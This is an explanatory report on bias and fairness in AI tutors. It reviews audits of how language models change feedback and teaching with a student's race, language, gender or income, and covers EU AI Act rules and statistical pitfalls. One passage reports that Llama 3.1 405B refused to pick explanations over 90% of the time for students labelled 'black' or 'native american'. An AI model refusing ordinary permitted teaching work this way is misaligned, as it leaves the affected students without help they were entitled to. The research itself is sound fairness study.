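| Priority for those furthest behind | Do more for the weaker writer, once it has found out who that is |

Suppose the tutor asks both students, "Does your evidence substantiate your claim?" The tutor has treated them the same, but Ana may not know the word "substantiate". Kizilcec and Lee explain that American discrimination law calls this kind of problem disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The law distinguishes it from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group.

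To adapt the teaching, the tutor could ask, "How do you know the students were late because they were tired?" That question would work just as well for Ben. For the grammar, it could tell each of them that the first sentence is about last year and ask which word should change. If Ben writes "started" straight away, he can move on. If Ana isn't sure, the tutor can show her "walk" and "walked" and let her try again. But if she also writes "started" straight away, she should get no more help with the grammar than Ben did.

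A tutor would fail to meet this standard if it corrected all of Ana's grammar mistakes but asked only Ben about his evidence. Ana might get more and friendlier comments than Ben, but she would get no practice defending an argument. An evaluator who only counted comments could conclude that the tutor favoured her.

You can't tell from the two replies whether the tutor meets either equal-learning standard, because both standards compare averages across many students and require a later test. If English learners and other students start at the same level, equal gains produce equal outcomes, so the standards differ only when one group starts behind.

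Priority is hard to apply because the paragraph doesn't show who is further behind. Ana may have spent an hour on it with a dictionary, while Ben wrote it in two minutes. She may argue very well in Portuguese and lack only the English, in which case Ben could need more help with the argument. Since an AI tutor can talk to both students at once, priority matters more for scarce resources, such as the teacher's time.

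If the two paragraphs differed only in the names on them, same treatment and adapted quality would both require the tutor to respond to them in the same way, because a name doesn't show what a student needs.

### When the better tutor costs more

So far, Ana and Ben have been using the same tutor. But if richer students pay for a strong model while poorer students use a cheap one, the quality of teaching will depend on family income, even if each model treats all its users alike.

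Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, proposes a way to measure this gap. For each student's question, take the quality score of the reply from the premium service and subtract the score of the reply from the budget service. The gap is the average difference over all the questions:

Δ = average of (premium quality − budget quality)

Xu used GPT-5 as the premium tutor and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the cheap one. GPT-5 then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria and combined the scores into a weighted average. GPT-5's own replies averaged 4.874 and the cheap model's averaged 4.400, a gap of 0.474.

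The FairTutor system aims to narrow the gap without using GPT-5 for every question. The cheap model plans how to teach, drafts a reply and scores its own draft. If the draft is nearly good enough, the cheap model rewrites it. If the draft is wrong, unsafe or still too weak after rewriting, the system sends the question to GPT-5. This raised the average quality to 4.760 and cut the gap to 0.114, at an estimated 28% of the cost of always using GPT-5.

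Xu also compared FairTutor with two simpler systems, and had a different model, DeepSeek-V4, score all the replies again:

| Budget service | Gap, judged by GPT-5 | Gap, judged by DeepSeek-V4 | Share of questions sent to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 0.474 | 0.277 | 0% |
| Sends hard questions to GPT-5 | 0.331 | 0.216 | 34% |
| Sends questions to GPT-5 when the cheap reply scores badly | 0.179 | 0.179 | 28% |
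| FairTutor | 0.114 | 0.142 | 18% |

GPT-5 was both the premium tutor and the judge, so it may have favoured its own replies. With DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, the original gap was much smaller, and FairTutor closed about half of it instead of three quarters. FairTutor's improvement over the cheap model alone is still too large to be explained by chance, but its lead over the next best system could be due to chance.

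The test also used only 50 synthetic questions, with one reply to each, so it doesn't show how the gap would change over a conversation with a real student.

The overall score may also understate the difference in teaching, because correctness has the largest weight and even the cheap model was usually correct. On scaffolding alone, GPT-5 scored 4.64, FairTutor 4.38 and the cheap model 3.64. Students on the budget service would therefore mostly get correct answers, but less help reasoning towards them.

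Xu's measure compares services at different prices, and Xu leaves demographic differences to later work. The measure could be zero even if both services taught English learners badly. It would also fall if the premium service got worse, so it should always appear alongside the quality scores.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, it lists four uses:

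- deciding on admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- detecting cheating during tests.

An ordinary AI tutor might seem to fall under the second use. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, quotes the act as including cases where the outcomes are "used to steer the learning process". A tutor that gives a student an easier problem after a wrong answer does something very similar.

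The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define this use more narrowly, as summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a formal unit of teaching. They exclude formative evaluation, which gives students feedback while they are learning. The Commission therefore thinks that neither tutoring systems that give personalised feedback nor systems that adjust the difficulty of the work should count as high-risk.

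A tutor can still be high-risk because of how a school is meant to use it. In one of the Commission's examples, a learning assistant writes a report on each student at the end of a unit. If the teacher uses these reports to help decide grades, the assistant is high-risk, even though it also gives ordinary feedback. Similarly, the Commission says that a learning companion that reads text aloud for a student with dyslexia is not high-risk if nobody uses it for grading or assessment, but a system that recommends special-education placements is.

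The Commission reasons that tutors generally support learning and don't make final decisions about a student's education. But a tutor that gave one group of students easy drills all year could affect their grades even if it never graded their work. Under the draft guidelines, that tutor would not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The guidelines are not strictly binding, though the law firm Skadden expects them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

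The duties for high-risk systems include keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the law for education technology, explains that an amendment has postponed the duties for educational systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment also permits processing sensitive personal data to detect bias.

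That permission matters because an evaluator can't compare how a tutor teaches disabled and non-disabled students without knowing which students are disabled. Baker and Hawn recommend collecting this kind of information whenever possible, but they warn that it can identify people. If a class has only one indigenous girl, publishing results for indigenous girls in that class would reveal hers.

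## Does feedback on the same work change with the student's identity?

When researchers tell a language model who wrote an essay, its comments on the essay often change. How much they change depends on the model and on how the researchers convey the student's identity. It is harder to tell whether these changes make the teaching worse.

The usual test is a matched-prompt audit. The auditor asks a model for feedback on a piece of student work, submits the same work again with a different description of the student, and compares the replies. Since the work is identical, a consistent difference must come from the description. If Q(e, a) is the auditor's measurement of the feedback on essay e with label a, the effect of using label a instead of label b is

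average over all essays of Q(e, a) − Q(e, b)

Averaging over many essays evens out the chance variation between replies. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) also resubmitted 300 essays unchanged to see how much the feedback varied by chance.

### Six hundred essays, twelve descriptions

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Half the essays were about whether a school should require community service, and the others argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all well out of date by late 2026. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports that classroom tools such as MagicSchool commonly run on models like these.

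In the basic prompt, the researchers asked the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on passages in the essay in the way that best addressed the student's needs. In twelve other versions, they added one sentence describing the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." Each model therefore commented on each essay 13 times.

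Tan and colleagues identified the words a label added to the feedback by comparing it with feedback for a contrasting label, such as White, male or motivated. For English learners and students with learning disabilities, they compared it with feedback from a prompt that didn't describe the student.

Suppose "grammar" appears 60 times in 10,000 words of feedback for one label and 30 times in 10,000 for the other. The log-odds ratio is

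ln[(60/9,940) / (30/9,970)] ≈ 0.70

A ratio of zero would mean the word was equally common on both sides. But a word that appeared only six times on one side and three on the other would also score about 0.70, which could easily be luck. The researchers therefore divided each ratio by its standard error to get a z-score. The standard error is roughly √(1/60 + 1/30) = 0.22 for the common word, giving a z-score of 3.1, and √(1/6 + 1/3) = 0.71 for the rare word, giving a z-score of 1.0. They also added imaginary occurrences of each word to both sides, in proportion to how common the word was overall, which pulls the ratios for rare words towards zero.

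The researchers kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. About one word in 20 would pass the z-score test by chance, so 1,000 candidate words could yield 50 false ones. To guard against this, they focused on words that passed for more than one model. They also removed words about the essay topics, then took the top 20 for each label.

### What the labels changed

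Words typical of feedback to English learners included "spelling", "verb", "tense" and "apostrophe". The words "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" appeared less often in their feedback. One comment told an English learner that capitalising "I" is "an important rule in English grammar". Without the English-learner label, a typical comment asked for more specific examples to support a claim.

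The words "powerful", "experience" and "systemic" appeared more often in feedback to students labelled Black, "family", "cultural" and "English" in feedback to those labelled Hispanic, and "love" and "empathy" in feedback to girls. One model suggested that a Hispanic student mention "family responsibilities" as a reason for having little time. Another comment recommended community service for "girls like us".

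Tan and colleagues then measured concentration, the percentage of words in the feedback that are on a label's list of 20 words. They left out very common words and words about the essay topic. The next table shows their estimated changes added to the average for feedback given with no description of the student.

| Label | No description | With the label | With the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
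| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | Not tested |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | Not tested |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high achievement) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |

Calling a student an English learner raised the share of words associated with that label by 3.8 percentage points, from about five in every 100 counted words to nearly nine. Calling a student Black nearly tripled the share of words associated with that label, though the increase was smaller, at 1.9 points. The label "White" also slightly raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black students, so mentioning race at all brought in some language about identity.

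The researchers chose the English-learner words because they were more common in feedback with that label than without it, then measured the difference in the same feedback, so it was almost guaranteed to be a rise. They could have avoided this by using the feedback on half of the essays to choose the words and the feedback on the other half to measure them. But with 2,400 sets of comments for each description, luck in choosing the words is unlikely to explain rises this large.

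Words typical of feedback to low achievers, such as "should", "error" and "unclear", were common even when the student had no label. In The Hechinger Report, Tan described this ordinary feedback as rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Adding the label "high achievement" cut these words by 40%, the largest reduction for any label.

### Praise in place of criticism

Human teachers also comment differently on the same work depending on the student's race. Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise* describes an experiment led by the psychologist Kent Harber, in which 113 white teachers commented on a poorly written essay. Harber's team had written the essay, but the teachers believed it was by a white, Black or Latino student who would read their comments. They gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Black or Latino, a pattern researchers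 call positive feedback bias. Teachers showed this bias toward Latino students whether or not they had support from their colleagues and administrators, but toward Black students only if they lacked that support.

Feedback withholding is a related bias in which the evaluator leaves out criticism, with or without adding praise. Croft (2011), in *The feedback withholding bias*, asked people to highlight good and bad writing in an essay. They highlighted less of the bad writing when the author was Black than when the author was white, but just as much of the good writing. The people who withheld the most criticism were those who wanted to control their biases because of what others might think, not because of their own values.

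Tan and colleagues think the models show both biases. They report that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up on human biases. That is plausible because the models learned from human writing, but the audit didn't test where the behaviour came from. Developers also train models not to offend people, which might have a similar effect.

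Kinder feedback can be less useful. A student who reads "Your personal story is powerful!" may enjoy it, but if nobody mentions that the essay has no evidence, the next essay may not have any either. Tanya Baker, who runs the non-profit National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report she worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

In *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999), Black students who received criticism by itself were less motivated than White students who received the same, and rated the evaluator as more biased. The researchers contrast this with criticism accompanied by, among other things, an appeal to high standards. This suggests that a tutor should change how it presents criticism instead of leaving it out. It could do that for every student, since telling a White student that the standards are high does no harm.

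### What can word counts show about teaching?

Word counts are good evidence that the feedback changed but weaker evidence that it got worse, because nobody in this audit rated the comments for quality or asked students to revise their essays.

They are also relative measures. If a model gave English learners the usual comments on their argument and added five on grammar, the share of words about argument would fall even though the students received no fewer comments on it. The example comments suggest that grammar comments replaced comments on argument, but an auditor would have to count each kind to be sure.

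The counts also don't support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that feedback for Black students assumed limited English, which they also conclude about feedback for Hispanic and Asian students and English learners. Black students saw the words "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" less often than White students did. The better reading is that the models withheld corrections from Black students, while they gave Hispanic students more advice about their English.

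In the paper's word list, "grammatical" and "correct" were more typical of feedback to motivated students, while "why", "how" and "explain" were more typical of feedback to unmotivated ones. Sparks's news story wrongly says that "unmotivated" students got more basic edits, such as spelling and grammar.

The lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the topic. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, the top words for learning needs and motivation overlapped by 63% to 72%, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38%. They point out that many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. Still, the analysis covered only two topics, so models may not generally use "systemic" with Black students.

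A better test of teaching quality would have experienced teachers read the comments without seeing the label. They could mark whether each comment was correct, whether it addressed the essay's main weakness, and whether the student would know what to do next. Students could then revise from the comments, and other markers could score the revisions.

### Which differences could be fair?

The standard of adapted quality lets a tutor respond to needs but not to groups, so comments on an identical essay should not change with the student's race or gender. Supporters of culturally responsive teaching might reply that acknowledging students' identities can keep them interested, but a teacher who does this well knows something about the particular student. A model with no other information about a Hispanic student is only guessing when it suggests family responsibilities.

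Some differences in feedback for English learners could be fair. Simpler wording might help, and so might explaining a rule instead of just correcting a word. Leaving out comments on the argument, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, is much harder to justify.

The models often recommended shorter sentences to students with learning disabilities. That is good advice for anyone whose sentences are too long. A disability might be a reason to give the advice more simply or one step at a time, but it doesn't affect whether a sentence is too long. The same goes for low achievement, because the essay is better evidence of how well the student writes than a remark about the student's standing in class.

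In fairness, the prompt asked the models to address the student's needs and then told them one thing about the student. A person given that prompt might well assume the fact was there for a reason. The audit therefore tests what happens when someone supplies a label and seems to want it used, which developers who advertise personalisation may also be doing. Tan and colleagues want developers to state openly how a model should respond to students' characteristics, rather than have models ignore them altogether.

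A teacher can also describe what a student needs without mentioning group traits such as race or first language. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas whom Sparks interviewed, built her own AI writing coach and avoids giving it background about students. She might instead tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and that the goal is four or five, which gives the model something it can act on.

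### Earlier audits found different biases

*Implicit bias in large language models* (2024), an early audit by Melissa Warr and two colleagues, tested how ChatGPT 3.5 evaluated identical student writing when the description of the student changed. According to *BAIS* (2023), on Punya Mishra's blog, scores did not differ significantly between students labelled Black and White. But the model gave lower scores to students described as poor or attending public school than to those described as affluent and attending an elite private school. Warr and colleagues see this as hidden racial bias, since school type and income are linked to race in America. It could also be class bias, and a prompt that mentions only the school can't separate the two.

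The same problem came up in a later test, in which the student liked either rap or classical music. The scores and the reading level of the feedback differed significantly between the two. The researchers first concluded that the AI was "racist", but *Racist or just biased* (2024), on Mishra's blog, admits that confirmation bias may have contributed to that conclusion.

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told nine models that they were teaching, for example, a "low-income" student about exchange rates. The models either chose from ready-made explanations at several levels of difficulty or wrote their own; the study used no student work. The researchers tested 27 such characteristics and counted any difference in difficulty between related groups as bias, whichever group got the harder text.

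The bias was largest for income and disability, and smallest for race and sex. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example about trading apples, and to a high-income student with one about international business. The direction of the bias could change with the task. When GPT-4o chose between news articles, it gave disabled students harder ones than non-disabled students, but when it wrote explanations, it gave disabled students easier ones.

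A high bias score doesn't necessarily mean a big difference in difficulty, because Weissburg and colleagues divided the differences by the spread of scores within each set of related groups. Their prompt also asked for an explanation that suited the student's prior knowledge but gave no information about the student except the label, whereas a sensible tutor would have asked the student a question first.

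The bias scores also exclude refusals, which may be the worst treatment, since getting no explanation is surely worse for a student than getting one at the wrong level. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation more than 90% of the time for students labelled "black" or "native american", and less than 20% of the time for every other group.

### One tutor, several models

These audits all tested general models with a short prompt. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested a product, the maths tutor LiveHint AI, with different underlying models. LiveHint AI's maker, Carnegie Learning, worked with the researchers and describes the study in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

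In one study, researchers sent AI tutors messages from simulated students. They varied the messages by adding a statement such as "I am Spanish", switching from American to Indian English, or putting in typos and slang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than the other models to switch to Spanish when a student mentioned being Spanish, and to add explanations and simplify its language when a message contained typos or slang.

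A student who types badly may be confused, but may also be on a phone or in a hurry, so simplifying the maths could give them more help than they need. A student might welcome an answer in Spanish or be insulted by it, and Carnegie Learning suggests letting students choose the language.

A tutor's fairness can therefore change when its maker changes the model, even if the instructions and lessons stay the same. Carnegie Learning built LiveHint so that each part can use a different model, so an audit result may no longer hold after the next update.

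### Newer models and weaker cues

Du and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, though their makers have since released stronger ones. They used 600 student essays and looked only at gender. In one experiment, the prompt said the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

They converted each set of comments into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how far the feedback for John was from the feedback for Emily. The cue made a significant difference for three of the six models:

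| Model | Effect of John versus Emily, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | No significant difference |

GPT-5 mini's feedback changed less than the older GPT-4o mini's, which is encouraging, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The prompts changed the type of school as well as the student's gender, so some of the difference in feedback may have been due to the phrase "all-girls school".

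In the other experiment, Du and colleagues swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" for "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models, but the reverse change had no clear effect. The researchers see this as a sign of gender bias. But the two comparisons used different essays, so the topics may explain some of the asymmetry.

The distance between embeddings doesn't show which student got better feedback. Du and colleagues read the comments and found that those for male students offered more choice, while those for female students were more controlling. Tan and colleagues' word list seems to show the opposite, since "consider" and "may" were more typical of feedback to girls. The models and prompts differed, so both findings could be right, but neither is a safe basis for a general claim about how AI treats girls.

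Most teachers won't type a student's race into a prompt, so weaker cues such as names matter more. Tan and colleagues repeated their audit with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily in place of labels. When the name was associated with Black students, the feedback used more of the words typical of feedback to Black students. But the effects of names were often noisy, and they were smaller and less consistent than those of labels. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whole tutoring conversations, also found that the effects of names vary by model and subject. A tutor connected to a school's records may still receive the labels, even if no teacher types them.

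Results from other fields are another reason to be cautious about names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical decisions in which none of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, 36 independent comparisons with no real differences would have an 84% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold. The paper also cites work showing that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions, even about which group a model favours.

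### When no difference means little

Some audits in education found no bias, but several of these results are weak. *Dollar General or Whole Foods*, a study presented in April 2026, gave eight older models two versions of a maths worksheet. In one, a mother buys quinoa at Whole Foods, and in the other she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain. Both versions had four correct answers out of six. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the richer student about 10 points higher, and GPT-4 Turbo about 2.

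Five of the other models showed no difference, but only because they gave full marks every time, despite the two wrong answers. Their scores therefore don't show whether they would treat the same mistake differently for different students. Each model also marked the same two worksheets 30 times, which shows how consistent it was on that pair, but not how it would treat other work.

*Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, by the tutoring non-profit UPchieve, compared AI estimates of students' maths ability with their real test scores. It found no significant differences between racial groups for GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. But it covered only 66 tutoring sessions, divided among several groups, so it could have missed a fairly large bias. It also found that the models tended to rate students as weak if they said they were bad at maths, whether or not they were, which would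 disadvantage modest students from any group.

UPchieve had planned to have models rewrite students' messages in African American English and in a mixture of Spanish and English, then see whether the scores changed. It dropped the plan because the rewrites were outdated, stereotyped or in ordinary Spanish instead of a mixture.

*Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of …* instead started with real maths answers that contained non-standard English and converted them to standard English. Small changes in the number of dialect features did not affect GPT models' scores, although changing the prompt did. This is reassuring about marking maths, where the answer matters more than the wording, but it doesn't show that a tutor would comment equally well on standard and non-standard versions of an essay.

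*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how to test for this. The auditor collects realistic messages, rewrites them in different dialects, sends each version to the chatbot repeatedly and compares the quality of the replies. The framework uses Khanmigo as a hypothetical example. Changing the dialect cue also changes the student's words, so the auditor has to check that both versions ask the same question and show the same understanding. People who speak the dialect are better placed to check this than the models UPchieve tried.

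## Does the quality of a whole tutoring conversation change with the student's identity?

Feedback on a finished essay is a single reply, but in a tutoring conversation a label could affect every turn. It might change whether the tutor notices a mistake, how gently it corrects the student and how soon it gives away the answer. Researchers can't test this by replaying a real conversation under another name because, as *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out, a different first reply may lead the user to write different messages afterwards. Researchers therefore need a student who can respond to whatever the tutor writes and take the same lesson many times.

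*EduFair-Bench*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, tests this with a simulated student. All five tutors it tested showed gaps between groups, but many of them may be gaps no larger than chance would produce.

### One student, five tutors and nine labels

The maths questions come from SocraTeach, a collection of 35,151 problems with tutoring dialogues. The researchers kept 907 problems that seemed to need real tutoring. The original dialogues for these had at least four exchanges, the student made at least two mistakes and later got something right, and the tutor never gave the answer away. The researchers added 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions from the science question set SciQ, after removing those that mainly asked for a definition.

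Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, plays the student in every conversation. Its instructions describe a struggling, unmotivated pupil who makes mistakes and often asks for the answer. The tutor's instructions are to guide the student without giving the answer away. A conversation ends when the tutor states or confirms the answer, or after ten turns.

In the main test, the tutor's instructions also contain one fact about the student:

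| Characteristic | What the tutor reads about the student |
|---|---|
| Gender | "female" or "male" |
| Immigration | "native-born" or "immigrant" |
| First language | "English" or "a language other than English" |
| Family income | "low-income", "middle-class" or "high-income" |

Each tutor taught each question once under each of the nine labels. The simulated student never saw the label, so it could not change its behavior to match.

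In a second test, the tutor saw only a name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. A third test told both the tutor and the simulated student the student's gender, sometimes inconsistently. The student might be told "You are female" while the tutor was told the student was male.

Two of the tutors were small general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A third, TutorRL-7B, was Qwen2.5-7B after the reinforcement learning described in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. The others were DeepSeek-R1-70B, a large Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-5 mini on only 272 maths questions and 150 questions in each science.

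### Scoring the conversations

An AI judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labelled each tutor turn on five measures adapted from MRBench:

| Measure | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Mistake recognition | Does the tutor respond to the student's actual mistake? |
| Answer leakage | Does the tutor reveal something the student should have worked out? |
| Scaffolding | Does the tutor set a specific smaller step without also answering it? |
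| Actionability | Does the turn leave the student with real thinking to do? |
| Corrective tone | Does the tutor soften the correction? |

The first and last measures apply only when the student has just made a mistake. A conversation's score on each measure is the share of relevant turns that received the label, so a tutor that scaffolded in three of four relevant turns scores 0.75.

The researchers also measured the tutor's number of turns, the average number of words per turn, the share of turns containing a question mark, and the ratio of the tutor's words to the student's. A higher value on any of these isn't necessarily better or worse. But these measures don't depend on the judge's opinion, and a consistent difference between groups of students would show that the tutor was treating them differently.

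To check the judge, three specialists in AI for education labelled 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations. Agreement between the judge and the specialists ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The specialists had refined the criteria by discussing disagreements on what appear to be the same 18 conversations, so agreement on new ones may be lower. The sample also covered only three of the five tutors.

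The judge tended to credit the tutor for asking a question even when the tutor then answered it itself. The researchers argue that this error affects both groups equally and so can't create a gap between them. That is true only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both groups. If it did this more often for immigrants, the judge would miss part of a real difference in teaching.

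### An effect size based on ranks

Suppose a tutor teaches five questions to a student labelled "immigrant" and the same five to a student labelled "native-born". Subtracting one scaffolding score from the other gives differences of 0.2, 0.1, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.15. We rank these by size, ignoring the signs:

| Difference | Rank | Added to |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 | W− |
| 0.10 | 2 | W+ |
| −0.15 | 3 | W− |
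| 0.20 | 4 | W+ |
| 0.30 | 5 | W+ |

W+ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences, 2 + 4 + 5 = 11. W− is the sum for the negative ones, 1 + 3 = 4. The effect size, called the rank-biserial correlation, is

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−) = (11 − 4) / (11 + 4) ≈ 0.47

An r of 1 means that one group scores higher in every pair that differs, −1 means that the other group does, and 0 means that the differences in each direction balance. If the differences are all about the same size, an r of 0.10 means that one group scores higher in 55% of the pairs that differ and the other in 45%.

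Like Cliff's delta, r depends on the order of the differences, not their size. Pairs with equal scores don't count towards W+ or W−, so a tutor could have a large r even if 450 of its 500 pairs were tied and only the remaining 50 leaned towards one group.

The researchers treat an r of at least 0.10, in either direction, as large enough to matter in practice. They take this threshold from Funder and Ozer's *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), which describes an effect of 0.10, if "reliably estimated", as still small for single events but potentially important as events add up. The paper also warns that values of 0.40 or more in psychology are likely to be gross overestimates.

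### The main results

For most of their results, the researchers averaged the absolute value of r over the five teaching measures. This is the "average gap" in the next table. The first column of figures shows its average across all three subjects and all four characteristics.

| Tutor | Overall average gap, stated labels | Largest average gap, stated labels | Largest average gap, names only |
|---|---|---|---|
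| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.205 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.113 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.115 | 0.281 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.115 | 0.206 | 0.152 |

The largest gap of all, 0.281, was for DeepSeek-R1-70B teaching physics to students with different first languages. The same tutor had a gap of 0.216 for immigration in physics. The researchers conclude that language and immigration labels produce larger gaps than gender and income labels. For language, the averages across all tutors and subjects support this. For immigration, they don't:

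| Characteristic | Average gap across tutors and subjects |
|---|---|
| First language | 0.120 |
| Family income | 0.102 |
| Immigration | 0.097 |
| Gender | 0.084 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gaps when the tutor was given a label for the student's identity, but the largest single gap when it was given only a name. That gap was 0.205, in physics, between students whose names suggested different genders and different ethnicities, such as Michael and Ji-Yoon.

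Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only one name, so an effect of the name "Ji-Yoon" could look like an effect of being an Asian girl. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* used two names per group to separate these effects. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In an example from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, changing "5" to "some" in a request removed the difference between the replies to two names.

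### Did training for teaching make the tutor fairer?

TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to teach. The researchers conclude that this training moved the bias from some measures to others instead of removing it. In physics, the gap in corrective tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in mistake recognition rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The gap between students with different first languages rose in all three subjects.

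But the gaps for income and immigration narrowed in all three subjects, and the gap in mistake recognition in chemistry fell from 0.239 to 0.126. The overall average gap fell from 0.113 to 0.095. Training seems to have widened some gaps and narrowed slightly more of them. This was one training run on one small model, so it shows that training for good teaching doesn't guarantee equal teaching, but it can't show whether such training usually has this mixed effect.

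### When the tutor has the wrong gender

In the third test, the gaps were larger in 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject when the tutor's demographic information contradicted the student's. For GPT-5 mini in physics, the gap rose from 0.165 to 0.290. The researchers see this as evidence that the tutor's handling of demographic information is a major source of bias.

Eleven out of 15 is weak evidence of a pattern, because 15 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

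The comparison also doesn't isolate the tutor's behavior. Suppose that telling the simulated student it is female changes a score by S, and telling the tutor that the student is female changes it by T. When the information matches, the difference between girls and boys is about S + T. When it doesn't match, a girl described to the tutor as a boy is compared with a boy described as a girl, and the difference is about S − T. The mismatched difference is larger whenever S and T have opposite signs, even if the mismatch itself has no effect. Measuring T requires keeping the student's gender fixed and changing only what the tutor reads. The study includes the conversations needed for this, but the published table doesn't give that comparison.

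### Which students got the better teaching?

An average that ignores signs can't show who benefits. The bias scores that Weissburg and colleagues used have the same limitation. The appendix to *EduFair-Bench* does give the signed values, and these are the ones for first language with DeepSeek-R1-70B:

| Measure | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage (lower is better) | +0.076 | −0.137 |
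| Scaffolding | −0.185 | +0.233 |
| Actionability | −0.184 | +0.239 |
| Corrective tone | −0.234 | −0.164 |
| Mistake recognition | −0.208 | −0.632 |
| Average gap | 0.177 | 0.281 |

The paper doesn't say whether a positive number means a higher score for native speakers of English or for other students. If the sign means the same thing in both subjects, one group did better on all five measures in chemistry, but in physics that group did better only on mistake recognition and tone. The other group got more scaffolding, more useful next steps and fewer leaked answers in physics. The average gap is larger in physics, but the chemistry results look more like one group getting worse teaching.

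The reversal also makes it less likely that the tutor simply assumed students with another first language needed more step-by-step help, since that assumption should shift scaffolding in the same direction in both sciences. TutorRL-7B's scaffolding also reversed, from +0.172 in maths to −0.124 in chemistry. A tutor might really react differently in different subjects, but chance would also produce reversals like these.

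### How large a gap would chance produce?

A tutor with no bias would still produce different conversations on different runs, so r would rarely be exactly zero. Taking the absolute value makes all these chance differences positive, so the average gap is above zero even for a fair tutor.

*EduFair-Bench* doesn't report how far above zero it would be. The estimate below is an original calculation and does not come from the paper. Suppose n pairs are untied, and each difference is equally likely to favour either group. *Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Statistic*, a set of notes with a proof, shows that W− then has a variance of n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. The ranks add up to n(n + 1)/2, so

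r = 1 − 4W− / (n(n + 1))

and the standard deviation of r is

√[2(2n + 1) / (3n(n + 1))]

With more than a few pairs, r roughly follows a bell curve centered on zero, and its average absolute value is about 0.80 times its standard deviation.

| Untied pairs | Standard deviation of r | Average size of r with no bias | How often r reaches 0.10 in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 73% |
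| 50 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 150 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 907 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1% |

The researchers' method of ranking tied pairs could lower the standard deviations and average sizes by up to 13%, which doesn't change the overall findings much.

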